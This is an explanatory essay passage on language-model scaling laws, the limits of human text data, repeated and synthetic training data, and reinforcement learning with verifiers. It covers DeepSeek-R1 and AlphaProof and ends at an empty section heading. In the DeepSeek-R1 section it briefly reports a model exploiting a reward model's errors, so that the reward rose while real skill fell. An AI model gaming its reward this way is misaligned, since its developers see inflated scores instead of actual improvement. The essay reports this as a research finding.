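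That turned out to be a minor cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent $a$ in $N \propto C^a$, which was 0.88 in Kaplan's measurements before his team adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for batch size. On one of their two datasets it moved as follows:

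| Change, added to the ones above it | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to match each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model, with no lowering at the end | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It accounts for a small share of the computation in a large model but most of it in a tiny one, and Kaplan's team had not counted it. Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. In Kaplan's setup it lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the entire optimal training run for some small models. These models had to train on extra text to get past warm-up, so they seemed to need a lot of data, and larger models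 seemed to need hardly any more.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also traces the error to small models and to the parameters that Kaplan's team didn't count. Both explanations show that small runs can be used to forecast large ones only if nothing peculiar to the small runs affects the slope. Here, a few such details led developers to build oversized models for two years.

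Hoffmann's team had made a mistake too. The constants they published for their formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although their other two methods gave about 20 and they had trained Chinchilla with 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. Their constants, used above, give about 20 tokens per parameter. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the original fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop before it had found the best constants.

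The best ratio isn't always twenty tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and others that found a lower ratio was best for higher-quality text. Hoffmann's data also curved slightly at large compute budgets, which suggests that the best models at that scale might be even smaller and trained on even more text.

### How much text the rule requires

If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, then $N = D/20$, and the compute rule becomes

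$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{C}{0.3}}$$

Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, the text needed grows by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, each year. In six years, compute would grow about 16,000-fold and the text 125-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, far more than anyone used at the time, and called for more work on collecting data.

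A larger model can make up for some missing text, but the formula puts a limit on this. Suppose a developer has only Gopher's 300 billion tokens and wants to match Chinchilla. The text term stays at 0.132, so the size term has to fall to 0.025, which takes about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. Beyond that the returns run out quickly. Even an infinitely large model would still have the 0.132, and a developer with enough text could beat it with about 2.6 times Chinchilla's compute. (The formula assumes that a model reads each text about once.)

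Actual models have departed from the rule in both directions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. The table compares it with three earlier models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens by the rule, for the same compute |
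|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.0 trillion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 | 11 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion in use | 33 trillion | 670 | 5.7 trillion |

From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, training compute grew about 116-fold. Parameters grew only 2.3-fold while training tokens grew 50-fold, so on a logarithmic scale more than 80% of the increase in compute came from training on more text. By the square-root rule, text should have grown only 11-fold. It grew faster because GPT-3 was trained on less than a third of the text that the rule implies for its compute, and Llama on about a third more than the rule implies.

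DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on more than twice as much text as Llama, with roughly a quarter of the compute. Its ratio of tokens to parameters depends heavily on which parameters one counts. Counting all 1.6 trillion gives 21 tokens per parameter, almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio. The match is probably a coincidence, because Hoffmann's team derived the Chinchilla rule from models that, unlike DeepSeek-V4-Pro, use all their parameters for every token.

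### Extra text for a smaller model

Developers often deliberately train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers train small models on much more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheap to run.

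In an extreme case, Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a model with 37 billion parameters would reach the same loss after about 0.74 trillion tokens. Alibaba therefore used ten times the training compute and almost 50 times the text to get a model less than a quarter of the size. That can be worthwhile if customers use the model heavily, because generating each token takes less than a quarter of the computation. These numbers are rough, since 4,500 tokens per parameter is far outside the range in which Hoffmann and colleagues tested the formula.

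Epoch AI finds that training datasets for language models have grown 3.7-fold a year, while the rule implies 2.2-fold, the square root of the growth in frontier compute. Most of the gap comes from comparing all language models with only the largest. The dataset trend starts in 2010 and includes many modest systems, and compute for notable language models as a whole grew about 9.5-fold a year, which has a square root of 3.1. Training on more data than the rule recommends also helps explain the gap. Epoch counts the size of the dataset, which isn't always the amount of data the model trained on. It lists 370 billion tokens for GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion.

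Up to 2024, the amount of human text used to train language models grew along with compute. By contrast, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with far more compute than the first AlphaGo but without human games. For the newest language models, token counts are a less reliable measure of human data, because developers were running short of human text and had begun to add text written by models.

### Did the growth in compute mean that returns were low?

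Many readers took OpenAI's 2018 compute chart as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner than they had thought. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, Garfinkel argued that it could as easily be a sign that such AI would arrive later. People had already seen how much AI had improved, so if they learned that the improvement had taken far more compute than they thought, they should conclude that each unit of compute had achieved less.

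An observer who assumed that compute was following Moore's law would have expected it to double every two years. It was actually doubling every 3.4 months, or about seven times in two years, so each doubling produced only about a seventh as much progress as the observer would have thought. Garfinkel added that growth this fast couldn't last, for the reasons Carey had given. If compute was the main driver of progress, he wrote, progress would probably slow soon, and people would be "underwhelmed" by how far AI had got by then.

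He pointed out that people usually see fast-growing research budgets in other fields as bad news. Drug companies, for example, spend exponentially more on research than they used to but don't find new drugs any faster. He allowed that there might be good reasons to see AI differently. Perhaps AI needs some minimum amount of compute to match the human brain, in which case faster growth would help it reach that minimum sooner. He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, so it would be a poor guide to progress if the compute available to typical researchers mattered more.

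One reply accepted most of this reasoning but questioned how well anyone could observe progress. If capability is roughly compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, then learning that compute was higher than expected means either the algorithms were worse than thought or AI was already more capable than people had realised. Garfinkel's conclusion follows only if people had judged AI's capability correctly.

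Another critic argued in late 2018 that a shortage of engineers' effort was holding AI back more than a shortage of compute. His main evidence was a Stanford contest called DAWNBench, in which teams competed to train an image classifier as quickly and cheaply as possible. The starting entry took ten days and cost \$1,112. Less than a year later, a team from the teaching group fast.ai did it in 18 minutes for \$35, and in 30 minutes for \$14. Part of the gain came from using many more and newer chips, but on one machine with eight GPUs the time fell from 15 hours to 3 in four months. The winners mostly used known techniques that few others had bothered to apply. He reasoned that researchers short of compute would have adopted these techniques long before.

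Readers pointed out that some of the gain on the eight GPUs came from switching to 16-bit numbers. He conceded the point, but Google's own chips had used short numbers from the start, and training on one of them had still become 4.5 times faster. A stronger reply was that the contest used a small problem that researchers had more or less solved, and that needed about one ten-thousandth of AlphaGo's compute. Waste on small problems doesn't show that compute is plentiful for large ones, and may only mean that chips cost less than engineers' time. As a test, one reader suggested trying to reproduce the best recent results on a computer that people could have afforded ten years earlier.

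The two 2012 graphics cards used to train AlexNet would have needed about 9,500 years to train GPT-3 at 33% utilisation. Even if better engineering had made training a hundred times faster, it would still have taken about 95 years.

### The record since 2018

Garfinkel was right that the 3.4-month doubling in record training compute couldn't last, and the record stalled almost immediately. But his caveat about typical projects applied to language models. They still used far less training compute than the record, so they could keep progressing by catching up, even while the record hardly moved.

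He was also broadly right about the size of the returns, which scaling-law studies later measured directly. With the corrected constants, the avoidable part of the loss falls as $C^{-0.178}$ when the developer splits compute well. Increasing compute tenfold removes about a third of the avoidable loss, and increasing it fivefold each year removes about a quarter per year. Each further improvement of the same proportion takes several times more compute than the last.

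Chinchilla still exceeded expectations on MMLU, scoring 67.6% in March 2022. Before Chinchilla, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. A small fall in average loss can evidently accompany a large rise in exam scores, which an estimate of returns per unit of compute doesn't capture.

This success owed more to know-how than to compute. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and Chinchilla scored almost 24 points higher with less than twice the compute. Over a longer period, compute looks more important. Epoch AI estimates that about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 came from increases in scale and about a third from better methods. Some engineering gains shrink as models grow. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up and tuned the batch size and learning rate, the loss fell considerably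 for small compute budgets but only marginally for larger ones.

The critic who stressed engineering was therefore partly right, but better methods are hard to separate from more compute. Another participant in that debate had suggested that if most promising ideas fail, how fast researchers find the ones that work depends on how many experiments they can run. DeepMind, for example, learned that Gopher was four times too large by training more than 400 other models.

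## Using more computation when human text runs short

Under the square-root rule, fivefold yearly growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. People don't produce text nearly that fast, so developers who follow the rule will eventually run out of useful text. They can then use extra compute to train on the same text repeatedly, train larger models on it, or have a model write more. Most of these methods use more computation without search, because they don't test the results and keep the best.

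### How much public text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from Google's index, which holds roughly 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens.

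Much of this text is too poor to train on. Judging by how much developers discard to get the best results, Villalobos and colleagues took 10 to 40% of the web's text, after removing duplicates, to be usable. A model can profitably read good text more than once, though, and they counted this as multiplying the stock by two to five. With the geometric mean of each range, the estimate is

$$510 \times 0.2 \times 3.2 \approx 330 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

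So the published 300 trillion already includes the gain from repetition. The distinct, usable text behind it comes to only about 100 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), most likely in 2028. Training a model on that much text at 20 tokens per parameter would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. If the largest run of late 2026 is on the fivefold trend, at $4 \times 10^{27}$, runs will reach that level in mid-2028. If it is closer to $10^{27}$, as informal guesses suggest, they will reach it in the spring of 2029. Developers who train smaller models on extra text would use up the stock sooner. With five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the forecast moves to 2027.

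These dates are uncertain. In 2022 the same researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They postponed the date by four years after others found that carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated collections do, and that repeating data does little harm.

Other human text exists, but developers can't easily get it. Social media and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, but most of this text is private and held by competing companies. Even all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

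### Datasets in 2026

Published datasets are much smaller than the estimated stock. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice the 14.8 trillion it used for V3, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026). Alibaba had already used 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Many open models use far less. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion.

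In the 2024 forecast, the largest training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens to 58 trillion by 2026. Closed developers may well have reached that size. A training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would also need 58 trillion tokens, but the companies that could have done such a run don't publish their token counts.

On the estimates above, Elon Musk's claim that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted" is too strong, since 33 trillion tokens is about a ninth of the effective stock. But it is a third of the distinct, usable text, and a developer has presumably taken the best third first. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Musk's claim and a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined thinks this is the wrong way to look at the supply of data.

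Text also runs short much sooner in some languages than in others. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) notes that most languages have several orders of magnitude less text available than English. Anyone training a model mainly in one of those languages has therefore been short of text all along.

### Reading the same text again

Most developers of early large language models trained on each text about once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what further passes are worth. They assumed that the value of a pass shrinks by the same fraction each time, because the model has already learned some of what the text contains. If a model reads $U$ distinct tokens once and then repeats them $R$ times, the whole is worth as much as

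$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

fresh tokens. The constant $R^{*}$ sets how quickly the value fades, and the best fit was 15.4. Four passes mean three repetitions, so

$$\frac{D'}{U} = 1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right) \approx 3.73$$

Training on one trillion tokens four times improves a model as much as training once on 3.73 trillion unique tokens. It takes 7% more compute because the model processes four trillion tokens instead of 3.73 trillion.

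| Passes over the same text | Worth, in passes over fresh text | Extra compute compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 2% |
| 4 | 3.73 | 7% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 51% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 160% |
| No limit | 16.4 | no limit |

If a developer trains on the same text four times instead of once, and enlarges the model in step with the effective amount of text, training uses about 15 times as much compute. That equals 20 months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year.

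The formula probably overstates the value of repeated text. In one of the largest tests, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. But loss falls very slowly at that stage of training. By Muennighoff's constants, training on about 17% less fresh text would have raised the loss by the same 0.5%. That makes each repeated token worth about 0.77 of a fresh one, while the formula gives 0.91. The formula also assumes that extra passes never do harm, and it was fitted without most of the runs in which they did. With enough repetition a model overfits, which means it gets better at predicting the training text and worse at predicting other text.

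Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the loss curve for fresh text at each model size and read the value of repeated tokens directly from it. A token's second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token, which agrees well with the older work, but the results differ for later passes. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens had fallen to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes, whereas the older formula gives a value of 0.88 after five. For models trained on 300 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens lost half their value after about ten passes.

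They also estimated the point at which extra compute stops helping. With 500 million distinct tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the data. This takes about 40 times as much compute as one pass with a model of the usual size for that much data. Using more compute than that raised the predicted loss, however they divided it between model size and passes. Their main experiments used a single training recipe and models of at most 361 million parameters, so the exact stopping point may not apply to large models.

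The effect of repeating data depends a good deal on the training recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula and likewise finds a threshold beyond which repetition is counterproductive. But in a case study, stronger weight decay, a standard safeguard, cut overfitting by about 70%.

### Larger models and ensembles on the same text

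Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so it is harder for the model to memorise single passages. Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford used weight decay to study how good a model could get on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, less than a thousandth of the amount used to train GPT-3. With ordinary settings, making more passes over the data or adding parameters eventually worsened results, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then tuned weight decay for each model size, and the loss kept falling as the models grew. The best values for the largest models were about 30 times the usual one.

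The researchers got further with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and averaged their predictions. One theory is that this helps because a text contains many clues to the next word and each model learns to rely on different ones.

| Trained on the same 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
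| Best model with standard weight decay | 3.75 | measured |
| 300 million parameters, strong weight decay | 3.57 | measured |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| Eight models of 300 million parameters | 3.32 | measured |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | extrapolated |

With standard training, a developer would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result in the last row. That figure depends on two extrapolations, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated about the same gain.

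The compute this takes is enormous in proportion to the text. If each of the five models makes 16 passes, as the researchers' rule of thumb for ensembles implies, training them takes

$$5 \times 6 \times (1.4 \times 10^{9}) \times 16 \times (2 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

Under the 20-token rule, training on 200 million tokens would take $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, about 11,000 times less than the ensemble. At the same ratio, an ensemble trained on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take more than $4 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, nearly 9,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Nobody can use the full method on a frontier dataset, but a developer could adopt the stronger weight decay.

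Using more computation to make up for scarce text makes more sense for small, specialised collections. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama models with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight scored 40.6% on three sets of mathematics problems, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The comparison slightly favours the ensemble, because the researchers trained the single model with settings from earlier work. On the smaller dataset, changing the batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

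Villalobos and colleagues used Hoffmann's formula to make a rougher estimate for the whole stock of public text. If datasets stop growing at 300 trillion tokens, developers can still improve their models by making them larger, but the gains will level off at the improvement that about a hundredfold increase in compute would have brought if there were enough text.

### Rewriting web pages

Filtering discards well over half of the web's text, so developers have a reason to try to repair the discarded text. They ask a language model to rewrite a page's content in a clearer form, such as an encyclopedia article. Developers of several of the strongest open models now do this.

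*From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German language model. Its developers took 84 billion tokens of German web text that they had rated as educationally poor and had Qwen3-8B rewrite each page in the style of an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog, picked at random. The rewriting dropped repetition and chatter, which shortened the text to 73 billion tokens. A model with 2.7 billion parameters trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on pages that were originally good, and clearly better than one trained on poor pages.

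The rewriting took more compute than the training. At two operations per parameter for each token read or written, Qwen3-8B needed

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (84 + 73) \times 10^{9} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

Training once on the resulting text takes $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about half as many as producing it. The developers can reuse the text for later models, which spreads the computation used to produce it over more than one model.

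If rewriting worked equally well on all the text that developers now discard, the usable stock would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 10, since 10 to 40% is already usable. The actual gain would be smaller, because many pages have no content worth keeping. It is also unclear how much human text the German experiment saved. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its rewrites may add some knowledge from that training as well as improve the style.

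### Text with little human source material

A developer can also give the model only a topic or a type of problem and have it write from what it has learned. The developers of A.X K2, a Korean model, run a process that starts from existing documents alongside one that starts from a list of topics.

Models can generate a practically unlimited supply of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to the number of words of good-quality text in Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages. The difficulty is getting a model to write trillions of tokens without repeating itself.

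*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models trained on generated text. Most of them learned from 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which were generated by models. Problems worked out step by step made up nearly 17% of the total. The developers say their main constraint is keeping the generated text diverse, because at this scale it easily starts to repeat a few patterns.

Generating text on this scale takes much less compute than training on it. Training the 32-billion-parameter version on 22 trillion tokens takes $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If a model of the same size wrote the 10 trillion machine-generated tokens, that took another $6.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 15% more, though the real generators may have been larger or smaller. Generating this text and training on it would together account for just over half of the total compute. Without it, the dataset could have been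 no larger than 12 trillion tokens.

*K2-Horizon* doesn't compare these models with ones trained on an equal amount of fresh human text, so it can't show how useful a generated token is relative to a human-written one. Generated text must be least useful for teaching facts. Training on it can help a model recombine and use facts it has already learned, but can't teach it about an event or a local custom that was missing from its original training text.

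### Model collapse

Errors could build up if models learn from text that other models wrote. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the output of earlier models over several generations. According to Silicon Canals, rare content disappeared first, and later generations became narrower and accumulated their predecessors' mistakes. The researchers called this model collapse.

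Chance alone is enough to start it. Suppose one page in a million mentions some obscure fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million new pages. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

A second model trained only on those pages has no way to recover the fact, and it will lose others in turn.

One remedy for model collapse is to keep the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing it, and the models didn't collapse. Kim and colleagues object that these comparisons equalized neither compute nor data, but in their own experiment, adding generated text to the original data also avoided collapse and even improved on the earlier model. They had a 300-million-parameter model write new text without a prompt, then trained a fresh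 model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the model that wrote the text.

That is surprising because the teacher had seen only the same 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that the student in effect combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from a different random start, much as an ensemble does. The gain therefore came from more computation on the same human text. They tried only one generation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after ten.

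Other researchers now routinely keep the original text in the training mixture. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites every web page many times, and the mixture includes both the original pages and the rewrites. Developers can control such a mixture when they generate the synthetic text themselves, but they have less control when they collect new web pages, because they can't always tell which ones a model wrote.

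### When generated text involves search

The developers of K2-Horizon deliberately left most of their generated text unchecked. They didn't compare mathematical solutions with known answers or run the generated programs. They argue that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that discarding it would make the data less varied. They removed only text with obvious defects, such as endless loops or sentences that break off. This process uses a lot of computation to produce training data, but it isn't search in the way AlphaGo Zero's self-play was, because the developers don't use a score to choose which attempts the model learns from.

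Researchers can also search for a good recipe for making synthetic data, much as Zoph and Le searched for a good network. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared different prompts, source texts and rewriting models. The researchers judged each combination by training a new model from scratch on 21 billion tokens, then used the best combination to write a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

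*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) applies search to the training texts. A model with a billion parameters writes eight versions of each source text. Each version's score combines its quality and its faithfulness to the source, both rated by other models, with its estimated influence on a reference set of tasks, which has three times the weight of either rating. The writing model then learns from these scores by reinforcement learning.

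The scores in that method are largely other models' judgments, which can be wrong. When Villalobos and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, generated text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answer.

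## Reinforcement learning on language models

A program can check the answers to many mathematics and coding problems, and since 2024 developers have used this to bring search back into the training of their largest models. A language model tries each problem many times, a program finds the attempts that succeeded, and training makes attempts like those more likely. As with synthetic pretraining text, the model learns from text that a model wrote, but here every attempt has a score based on whether it worked, much as every game did in AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

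OpenAI announced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 but published little about its training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in enough detail for outsiders to estimate the compute.

### One training step

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning (RL) to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before RL, but Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

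Each training step starts with 32 questions. The model writes 16 answers to each, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. It must write out its reasoning before giving a final answer in a fixed format. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and a step produces 512 of them.

A verifier then scores the rollouts. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem, it compiles the code and runs it on test cases. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for following the required format. The verifier does not check the reasoning, so any method that reaches the right answer earns the same score.

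Next, the training program compares each rollout with the other 15 answers to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Correct answers count for more when they are rarer. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87.

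The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other answers. All tokens in an answer get the same credit, whether they belong to the key idea or to a false start. This works because helpful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, and over many rollouts the undeserved credit tends to cancel out. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, one safeguard limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and another penalises drift from a recent copy of the model.

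AlphaGo Zero's network also estimated who would win unfinished games. PPO, an older RL method for language models, trains a separate model to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This second model is usually about as large as the language model itself. Guo and colleagues left it out, partly to save memory and computation. They also argue that the final reward is hard to predict from an unfinished answer, because the language model may later correct a mistake and start again.

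Comparing answers within a group has one drawback. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

At a success rate of 50%, almost every group provides a training signal. At 5%, 44% of the groups provide none, and at 1%, 85% provide none. The method therefore needs questions near the limit of what the model can do, and a base model that already solves some of them.

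### Five million attempts

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which makes 5.3 million rollouts. Its list of reasoning questions has 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, so the model made about 60 attempts at each. (The paper also gives 1.6 passes over the data, which would imply about 208,000 questions with 26 attempts each.)

The main test was AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the score was 86.7%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Some of DeepSeek's pretraining text is newer than AIME 2024, so it may contain paraphrased questions that the filter for leaks missed.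 But leaks would also have helped the base model, which scored only 15.6%.

The answers also grew longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training, as the model rechecked its work more often. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both answer length and the score jumped. So some of the improvement came from using more computation to answer each question after training, which is important for later arguments about how well RL scales.

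Successful rollouts can also become training data for other models. To train DeepSeek-R1, its model for general use, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It combined these with 200,000 examples of other kinds to make a dataset of 4.3 billion tokens, which it also used to train smaller models without RL.

The verifier limited what DeepSeek could train on. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because no simple program could check whether a proof written in ordinary language was correct. For open-ended requests, it used a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers is more helpful. During training with this network, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, because the model was learning to exploit the network's errors. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last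 400 of 1,700 training steps.

### Few operations, many chip-hours

Generating a token takes $2N$ operations and learning from it takes $6N$, so generation accounts for a quarter of the RL compute if the model learns once from everything it writes. If half the groups of answers are useless for training and the developer drops them, the share rises to 40%. In AlphaGo Zero, which searched before every move, generation accounted for over 99%. R1-Zero ran its network once per token without searching among alternatives first, and compared only complete answers.

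Suppose R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens. Its RL then took about

$$8 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (5.3 \times 10^{6}) \times 10^{4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about 200 times as much as RL. The RL estimate leaves out attention and the passes through the comparison copy of the model. Including them could bring RL closer to 1% of the pretraining compute.

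RL's share was several times larger when measured in chip time. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours. That is 101,000 chip-hours, worth about \$200,000 at \$2 an hour. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the chip-hours used in pretraining. On these figures, the chips ran at about 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and at well under 10% in RL.

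Generating text is slow because a model can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each new token. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes and is used for only two operations per token, so the chip would have to work on about 300 answers at once to run at full speed. A mixture-of-experts model needs many more, because each answer uses only some of the parameters. In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can read a parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens.

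Long answers add to the delay. If one answer in a batch is ten times as long as the rest, most chips may finish early and wait. Khatri and colleagues reduced the waiting by letting some chips generate answers continuously while others updated the model and sent them the new parameters. The answers then come partly from a slightly outdated model, but training reached the same level with less compute. Checking answers also takes time. Guo and colleagues did little RL on software engineering because each program took so long to test.

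FLOP totals therefore understate RL's share of a developer's budget. A company could use half its chip time for RL and report only a modest increase in training compute.

### AlphaProof keeps the tree search

The language-model system closest to AlphaGo Zero is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check that every step follows from the previous ones. Lean solves the problem that made DeepSeek exclude proofs. It also gives mathematics something very like the rules of Go, because the checker determines exactly what remains to be proved after each step and detects when the proof is complete.

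AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's training method. The model proposes steps, a tree search explores them, and training on the successful proofs improves the model's next proposals. Most steps the search tries never appear in a finished proof, so AlphaProof uses far more computation per useful token than R1-Zero.

Self-play in Go creates new positions automatically, but a proof system such as AlphaProof needs statements to prove, and people had written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate mathematics problems written in ordinary language into millions of Lean statements. A mistranslation does limited harm, because the result is usually still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

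At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in all. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations and trained on them during the contest, so training was part of solving them.

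A year later, another version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the time limit. This showed that exact rules and tree search, which had worked earlier as they had in Go, weren't the only way to reach that standard. Most of the growth in RL since then has been in methods closer to DeepSeek's.

### From one percent to parity

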